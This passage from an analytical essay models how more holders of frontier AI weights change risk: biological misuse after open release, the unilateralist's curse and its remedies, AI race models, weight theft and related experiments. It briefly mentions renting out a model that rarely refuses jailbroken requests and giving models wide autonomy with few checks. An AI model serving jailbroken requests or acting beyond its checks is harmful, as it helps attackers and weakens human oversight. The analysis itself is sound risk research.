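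The number of new users would be much larger than the number of able people. Righetti's three classes contain about 220 million people. If one in a hundred of them used the published model, that alone would be 2.2 million users. Most wouldn't have hardware that could run a frontier model, but they wouldn't need it, because a cloud company can download the weights, run them on its own machines and charge customers for each request. Those customers are users, not holders, so the number of holders might rise by a few dozen while millions of people gained access.

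A holder can have a similar effect without publishing the weights, by renting out a model that rarely refuses jailbroken requests, like the DeepSeek model in the NIST tests. But it keeps control over access, which it would lose by publishing.

Suppose each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of opening access in one of these ways. In percentage points, the expected yearly epidemic risk with n holders is then

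0.15 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^n)

where 0.9 at the front is the difference between Righetti's two risk estimates, and 0.9 inside the bracket is each holder's chance of keeping access closed.

| Holders | Chance that at least one opens access | Expected yearly epidemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.52% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.74% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.94% |

Risk from deliberate misuse levels off as the number of holders grows, because the second company to open access mostly reaches people the first has already reached. In practice, the risk is about 0.15 per cent a year if nobody has opened access and about 1.05 per cent a year if somebody has. Over ten years, that is 1.5 per cent and 10 per cent.

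Once one holder has opened access to a model, keeping other companies from publishing equally capable models does little to reduce misuse. Preventing the release of a stronger model still helps, because a stronger model could raise the share of people who succeed in the laboratory or make the attacks deadlier. In Righetti's calculation, either would further increase the expected deaths.

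## The unilateralist's curse among well-meaning holders

A holder that is neither hostile nor careless may still publish its model's weights because it mistakenly believes that doing so will do more good than harm. If any holder can publish without asking the others, the capability stays private only while every one of them thinks publication unwise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is that an action several people can each take alone will happen too often, even if all of them want what is best for everyone.

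One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, did. He had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and everyone else's restraint did not prevent it.

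### From one holder's mistake to the group's

Suppose N holders are considering the same action, such as publishing the weights of equally capable models. The action has a true value V*, positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each holder's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of the other holders' errors, and each holder acts if its estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

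If the action is harmful, a holder takes it only when its error is larger than −V*, since a smaller error leaves the estimate below zero. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*). The chance that all N holders refrain is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one acts is

P(N) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single holder has a 16 per cent chance of acting. The chance that somebody acts is 49.9 per cent with four holders (just past 50 in the paper) and 58 per cent with five. The table gives results for other values of V*.

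| Holders | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

For a mildly harmful action, a few holders are enough to make it likely that someone takes it, and further holders add little. For a very harmful action, the risk stays small and grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. But V* measures harm in units of the holders' typical error in judging it. A disastrous action therefore belongs in the right-hand columns only if holders can judge it fairly accurately, and their evidence about a new model may be poor.

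Careful holders can disagree widely about publishing weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: keeping the model behind a controlled service, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Each policy is best for some values of the thirteen inputs to Commey's model. Much depends on how soon capable attackers would obtain an equivalent AI model elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, they do so in about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders in 1.43 years. A holder that accepts those figures may conclude that keeping its weights private mainly delays defenders, while one that expects attackers to be slower than defenders may conclude that it mainly delays attackers.

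The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder wins and has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, when any member of a group can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the member with the highest estimate of the action's value. As the group grows, that estimate tends to get further from the truth, even though the average estimate tends to get closer.

The formula has the same form as the one for adding up the hazards of identical holders, with the chance of misjudging one decision replacing the chance of a catastrophe in one year. Holders face the decision to publish again at each new level of capability, so the risk accumulates. If five holders face a decision with V* = −2 ten times, and their errors are independent each time, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly at some point is 68 per cent.

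Extra holders also bring a benefit that adding up hazards leaves out. If an action would do good (V* = +1), a single holder wrongly refrains 16 per cent of the time, but two holders both refrain only 2.5 per cent of the time.

Holders also differ in how accurately they judge an action's value. Suppose four holders have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth, which tests its models less thoroughly, has errors twice as large. When V* is −1, the fifth has a 31 per cent chance of acting wrongly, about twice that of each of the others. When V* is −3, its chance is 6.7 per cent, about fifty times theirs. One well-meaning holder with poor information can therefore account for most of the risk of the most harmful actions, while the number of careful holders hardly matters. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems,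 adds that error-prone actors are also likely to carry out the action badly.

### Which decisions by holders fit the model

Publishing weights fits the unilateralist's curse best because one holder can do it alone, it affects everyone, and nobody can undo it. One reason a developer may underestimate the harm, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than it seemed in safety tests. The paper recommends independent evaluation before release and rejects any advance commitment to publish regardless of the risks.

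OpenAI's first open-weight model since 2019 illustrates how little one holder's caution may achieve. Özcan and colleagues recount that the company postponed the release, citing safety concerns. When OpenAI tested the model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The public would still have had comparable help if OpenAI had kept its model private. Özcan and colleagues conclude that well-intentioned assessments by individual developers cannot protect the whole system when several developers' models have similar abilities.

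The unilateralist's curse fits two other decisions less closely. A holder might give a model wide autonomy to act on real computer systems with few checks, or start an automated AI research run, in which a model works on building its successor. A single holder can do either while expecting good results. But the danger depends on how carefully that holder sets up and watches the system, and each further holder that does the same adds a separate danger. The holder can also stop a run that is going badly, though harm can occur before anyone notices the problem. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder for reversible actions.

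The curse also works in reverse when one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Suppose a joint pause in development would be worthwhile but would work only if all five holders took part. If each independently has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it a bad idea, the chance that at least one stays out is 58 per cent.

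The model assumes that everyone shares the same goal, so it does not cover a sect that wants mass death, a thief who wants money, or a company that publishes weights only to win customers. In practice motives are mixed, and Özcan and colleagues find both a belief in openness and strategic considerations behind open releases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for developers who race ahead because they fear a careless rival, but that is a competitive motive, which the original model excludes.

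### When holders share the same information

The formula assumes that each holder's errors are independent of the others'. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that real agents are likely to have overlapping information. AI developers read the same research and run many of the same public tests. If they all rely on a test that misses a dangerous ability, they will make the same mistake, even if their models have no flaw in common.

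Suppose part of the variance in each holder's error comes from a source that affects all holders equally. The table shows the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action with V* = −1.

| Holders | No shared error | Half shared | 90% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 34% | 16% |

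If all the error is shared, twenty holders are no more likely than one to take a harmful action, because they all act or all refrain. Even if 90 per cent of it is shared, they are about twice as likely as one to do so.

Shared error also makes it harder for holders to correct one another. If five holders voted on the action, a majority would wrongly approve it 3 per cent of the time with independent errors and 11 per cent of the time with half of the error shared. Holders therefore gain more from running separate tests and pooling the results than from all relying on the same test. Pooling gives them identical estimates, as a single test would, but much more accurate ones.

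### How holders could lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who knows that others could take the same action alone should become less willing to act, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

The first way is for holders to share their data and reasoning until they agree, or at least until the most optimistic one has heard the objections. This may fail if holders don't know who the others are, if describing the danger would spread it, or if they still disagree once they have all the facts.

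A holder can also allow for the curse in its own estimate, without speaking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others refrain, and in that case they probably know something against the action. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best common threshold for holders who reason this way. They assume that the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in holders' estimates. A lone holder should then act on any estimate above zero, but two holders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. With four holders, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one takes a harmful action with V* = −1 from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

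The remaining remedy is for holders to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. The paper's phrase for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Holders might follow an existing law, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. The table compares these remedies for five holders with independent errors.

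| Rule | Chance of taking a harmful action (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good one (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each requires an estimate of about 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| One holder decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Act on the average of all estimates | 1% | 1% |

Sharing estimates or voting works much better than private caution, and avoids both kinds of mistake. Requiring a second holder's agreement would also help. If ten holders each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring an action, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is 26 per cent. Better checking inside each organisation also helps. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example in which critics inside and outside each of ten groups cut its error rate from 10 to 3 per cent, which raises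 the chance that no group makes the mistake from 35 to 74 per cent.

Scientists have used group decisions before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI holders on different continents have less in common than those scientists, who shared a profession. National laws help only in part, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

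A vote among holders would also leave out some people whose opinions matter. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never developed the means to act because they thought the action was a bad idea. An engineer or investor who refused to build a frontier model because of the danger has no weights and so would have no vote, which biases the result towards the optimists. Another difficulty is that a holder could vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result, and so influence the others without giving anything up.

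### What fully rational holders would do

The formula describes holders who act on their own estimates without considering what they could learn from the others' restraint. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies the same situation in juries whose verdicts must be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a strategic juror votes as though they will. The paper finds that requiring unanimity can then lead to a high chance of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

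*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to the curse. Keeping a model private requires every holder to refrain from publishing it, just as a conviction requires every juror's vote. Suppose that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each holder has private evidence that is correct 75 per cent of the time. Each holder wants to publish if publication is more likely than not to do good.

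If every holder published whenever its own evidence was favourable, one holder's choice would matter only when all the others had unfavourable evidence. With three or more holders, the combined evidence would then be against publishing, so a holder that recognised this would refrain even with favourable evidence. But if every holder reasoned this way, none would ever publish. A holder could then learn nothing from the others' silence, and should trust its own evidence again. Holders can avoid this circle if each publishes on favourable evidence only some of the time, which is about 15 per cent of the time when there are fifteen holders. The table shows the chance that a harmful publication goes ahead.

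| Holders | Each follows its own evidence | Each allows for the curse | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 2% |
| Very many | 100% | 42% | 0% |

If holders are perfectly rational and allow for the curse but can't communicate, the risk of a bad publication levels off at about 42 per cent as their number grows, instead of approaching certainty. The chance that they miss a good publication also rises, from 14 per cent with five holders to 19 per cent with very many. Averaged over good and bad publications, a large group makes the wrong decision 31 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for a single holder.

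The result also depends on how bad a harmful publication would be. If the harm is large enough that holders require a 70 per cent chance of benefit before they publish, the limit falls to 12 per cent, but they miss 69 per cent of good publications. If they require a 90 per cent chance, no holder with evidence of this quality ever publishes, however many holders there are.

Real holders seem unlikely to keep to such a strategy. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proved that when identical agents all follow the best strategy they can share, none can do better by deviating alone. But if that strategy is randomised, a single agent can stop randomising without worsening the expected outcome, so it has no incentive to continue. If many agents stop, the curse returns. Letting holders talk to each other may be a sounder solution. *In Defense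 of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) found conditions under which jurors who can communicate vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer mistakes than any other voting rule.

### How people behave in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust their decisions as the theory recommends. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. The people who could force an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

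People usually acted too often. Many forced the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

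One of the games had two boxes, and the group opened the second box if any member chose to. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game, with behaviour fitted to the data of Lewis and colleagues. In groups of three playing for one cent, the simulated players choose the second box when they are about 76 per cent confident that it holds the prize, close to the best threshold of about 75 per cent. When the prize is a dollar, they require about 80 per cent, which is more cautious than necessary.

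In larger groups the simulated players hardly adjust. With twenty members and a prize of one cent, their threshold is still about 76 per cent, but the best threshold is about 94. When the second box is empty, such a group wrongly opens it nearly four times in five, compared with about one time in twelve at the best threshold. Baldava's figures approximate the experimental results, and a game for a dollar is very different from a decision about publishing weights. But the figures suggest that three or four frontier developers, who know the stakes and one another, might be about as cautious as they should be, while the twenty or more companies that now train their own models would be more likely to act too readily.

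### When the lone dissenter is right

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with the problem in much of ordinary life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most where no such system exists, as with rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and he writes that future AI is all three.

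*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that people who defied the majority have done more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that a principle of conformity would slow progress further, because loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone. It accepts that weapons technology needs special care, but maintains that the dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

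Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle throughout history would have made the world better. They suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that the curse corrected an opposite bias. In the 2013 version, they also suggested that humanity may have been lucky, since past acts of defiance could amount to a single long bet on science that happened to succeed.

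Even a good record for dissent is weak support for publishing weights, because a developer cannot reverse publication the way doctors could stop washing their hands if it didn't help. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience is a closer comparison. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not take the idea back.

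Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, is a harder case for the principle. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. Something similar could happen in an AI company if managers and most staff wanted to hide the results of a failed safety test. An employee who revealed the results would give outsiders the evidence they need to judge the company's decisions, while one who published the weights would decide for them whether the model should be released.

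## How extra competitors change the safety of a race

A new holder can also make existing holders more dangerous. Suppose nine companies each have a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and a tenth, equally careful company gets the weights. If the nine carry on as before, the combined hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points. If they respond by testing less and their hazards double, it rises by 1 percentage point, ten times as much.

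Companies might respond this way because a rival can get ahead while they are testing. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two company heads on the problem. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Any such agreement would have to include each new competitor.

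### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the other teams build nothing.

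A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter m sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability when m is 1, but only a quarter of that gap when m is 4.

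Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the team gains es × ε/m.
- Its AI becomes more likely to fail by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

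Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = m/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − m/(en) when m is below en, and zero otherwise.

With e = 1 and m = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. Only one AI is built, so the whole increase comes from teams taking less care. Each team's carelessness adds to the risk only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams, but the team gains as much as before from being careless.

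Risk can also stay at zero until the number of teams passes a threshold. With e = 1 and m = 4, every team takes full precautions when there are four or fewer. The risk is 20 per cent with five teams and 60 per cent with ten.

### What teams know about one another

If every team knows every team's capability, only the two most capable teams affect the outcome. If the gap between them is Δ and the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would have to set its own safety to s − Δ to win. It prefers to let the leader win if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety to the smaller of Δ/e and 1, and wins.

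Among n teams the average gap between the best two is m/(n + 1), so when m is below e the risk is

1 − m/(e(n + 1)).

The same formula holds when m equals e. When both are 1, it gives a risk of 67 per cent for two teams, 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten. Extra teams raise the risk because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader.

The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A team of any given capability therefore takes less care as n rises. But only the less capable teams choose less than full safety, and a larger field is more likely to have a highly capable winner. If capability matters a lot and enmity is moderate, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. The table gives the risk for e = 0.5 and m = 4.

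| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to its lowest with three or four. It is 4.0 per cent with five teams, and with seven it is far higher than with two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. AI developers don't seem to be in one of those situations, because they publish test scores and can try each other's products, though they can still hide what their unreleased models can do.

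### How theft narrows the lead

Stolen weights can add a team to the race or bring an existing team closer to the leader. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which all of them know. The gap between the best two is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20 per cent. The weakest team then steals the leader's weights, which raises its capability to 0.8. The gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent, even though the number of teams is the same and the thief still loses the race.

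An honest newcomer usually has a much smaller effect. One with a capability of 0.3 would not change the risk in this example, because the leader's nearest rival would still be at 0.5. With e = 1 and m = 1, adding a sixth team with a random capability raises the average risk from 83 to 86 per cent. A thief that matched the leader's capability exactly would raise it to 100 per cent.

In the model, a theft is less dangerous if the leader doesn't know about it. In the three-team example, an unsuspecting leader would keep its safety at 0.8. The thief could win by setting its own just below 0.7, for a risk of about 30 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the leader knew. This result doesn't justify hiding thefts, because the model lets the leader respond only by changing its safety level. A real company that discovered a theft could repair its security, warn its government or go to court. The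 model also ignores the danger from the loser's copy after the race.

A thief's gain may also be temporary. The thief gets the finished model but not the leader's engineers or computing power, so the gap can widen again when the leader trains its next model.

If everyone expects theft, the race may become less intense. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Losing to a rival would then matter less, which means a lower e in the model. If expected theft halved both the gap (Δ) and e, the leader's safety, Δ/e, would stay the same. An unexpected theft would narrow the gap without lowering e, so the leader's safety would fall.

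A leader may also share knowledge on purpose, in exchange for a promise that a thief would not have to make. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only when the gap between them is a suitable size.

### Luck, and losers that can also cause a disaster

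Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two assumptions in the original model. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their own two-team model, luck also affects who wins, and they call a race decisive if a small lead almost guarantees a win. At a decisiveness of 6 on their scale, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time.

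Luck makes the race safer because cutting corners buys a smaller increase in the chance of winning. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In the main example of Emery and colleagues, this holds only above a decisiveness of about 6. In less decisive races, where luck matters more, openness is safer than secrecy because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

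The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The more weight the loser has, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be less capable teams that cut more corners. Each team also bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. For example, if e is 0.9, m is 1.44, nobody knows any team's capability and luck plays no part, their formula gives a risk of 20 per cent when only the winner matters and 56 per cent when both teams matter equally. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* summarises a later version of the paper that keeps both findings.

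The version of the race in which losers matter is a closer fit when every holder keeps its copy of the weights, since a company that comes second does not delete them. Emery and colleagues expect the loser to matter about as much as the winner if AI improves gradually, because the laggards will then have highly capable systems too.

Even so, an average is not quite right for separate copies. If ten holders are equally careful, their average safety is the same as that of one holder, although ten copies can cause ten separate accidents. Suppose instead that every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model deploys its AI, and that a disaster from any of them ruins the outcome for all. If nobody knows any capability, each team does best to choose

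s = m(n − e(n − 1))/(en), or 1 if that is smaller,

and the chance that nobody causes a disaster is s multiplied by itself n times. When e is 1, each team takes exactly as much care as in the original model, but the risks of all the copies add up. With m = 4, five teams each choose a safety of 0.8. The risk is 20 per cent if only the winner's AI counts and 67 per cent if all five do.

Milder rivalry reverses the comparison. With e = 0.5 and m = 1, five teams face a 60 per cent risk in the original model. If all five deploy their AI, they take every precaution and the risk is zero, because a team that loses the race would still be worse off if its own AI caused an accident. Whether extra holders make a race more dangerous therefore depends heavily on how much they hate to lose.

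### Models that disagree about extra competitors

Newer models differ on whether extra competitors make a race more reckless. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that races with two competitors are the most reckless. In the model, each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold. The players then compete for a prize, and those with stronger AIs are more likely to win.

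In his worked example, the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

where π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the prize depends on strength. With α = 3, a player that is 10 per cent stronger than a rival has 1.3 times its odds of winning, and with α = 30 it has 17 times its odds. The table sets π to 0.1, so that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. It also shows the original race model with no information, e = 1 and m = 1, and a model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

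| Competitors | Polborn, α = 3 | Polborn, α = 30 | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% | 80% | 81% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only whether they rise or fall is worth comparing. In Polborn's model, a player in a larger field gains less from a small increase in strength, because it has many others to beat. It loses about as much in a catastrophe, since it loses everything either way. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, a team with more rivals is less likely to be the one whose AI fails.

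Polborn's result applies only to the safest outcome that players can sustain. His model always has another stable outcome in which everyone is as reckless as possible, since a player that holds back alone loses strength without lowering the risk. For the same reason, all players end up with equally loose restrictions, and the player most eager to win determines how loose.

A newcomer's eagerness to win can therefore matter far more than the number of players. With five players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 4.5 per cent. Adding a sixth player with the same π lowers it to 3.9 per cent, but adding one with π = 0.5 raises it to 16 per cent. The risk rises because the original five loosen their restrictions to keep up, even though they are no more eager to win than before.

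Polborn also assumes that all players face the same unknown threshold, so a second player at the same level adds no risk. This assumption fits a hidden flaw common to all advanced AI better than it fits separate accidents or misuse. If each player had an independent chance of catastrophe and behaved as in his example with α = 3, the combined risk would be 13 per cent with two players and 23 per cent with ten. Each player would be slightly less reckless with ten players, but not by enough to offset the larger number.

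A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

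In these results, the effect of restricting computing power also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend part of the increase on safety, but more dangerous when there are more. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too.

In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on developing stronger AI. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. With two labs, a lab will delay by a month only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. The threshold rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, it would be 0.25 points. Labs in a larger field need a bigger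 reduction because each one counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates and can take the prize from more rivals.

Two labs therefore use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 per cent and four use 95 per cent. Gan fixes safety work at 5 per cent, so 95 per cent is the maximum and a fifth lab adds nothing. That limit partly explains the levelling off in the table. The 75 per cent risk for three labs is also an input, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

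In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of labs. In another version, each lab adds its own fixed hazard, which is closer to a situation where several actors each hold a copy of the weights. In that version, the incentive to race peaks at three labs and weakens slightly with four or five. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because the extra labs add more hazard than the slower pace removes.

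Gan finds that sharing could end the race: if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. Real releases, however, come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. The model also leaves out misuse by people outside the labs, so it does not show that publishing weights is safe. It does help explain why theft has the opposite effect from sharing, since the thief gets the leader's work and shares nothing in return.

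### Whether competitors can see each other stop

In most of these models, each competitor decides once. In a longer race, companies can watch their rivals and respond, so openness may help. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. If the two firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until a disaster happens.

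*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume development. Risk depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

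Extra holders could make this kind of restraint harder in practice, especially if some are secret. A company can't tell whether a thief has stopped if it doesn't know the thief has the weights. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models tie the danger to the most advanced firm alone, so they leave out the hazard from every other holder's copy, even that of a firm just behind.

### An experiment with pairs of players

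Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, each playing a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize but risked losing everything, and this risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices.

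The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had made in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent instead of 60. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. A third group, added later, had a maximum risk of 10 per cent and differed from the other two, but the paper's figure caption and regressions give opposite directions for the difference.

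The clearest other pattern was that players followed their rival's last move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that one holder's recklessness spreads to others, although the analysis cannot prove that the rival's move caused the response.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's opening move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

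The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, so nobody could cause a disaster for both. Real developers share the danger, which might make them more careful than the participants or might tempt them to leave the caution to others. Each game had only two players, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of extra competitors. Testing that would require varying the size of the group while keeping the prize and the risks the same. Larger groups should become reckless sooner if people copy any reckless rival they see, but one reckless newcomer might make little difference if people respond to what most of their rivals do.

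## Onward leakage from each holder

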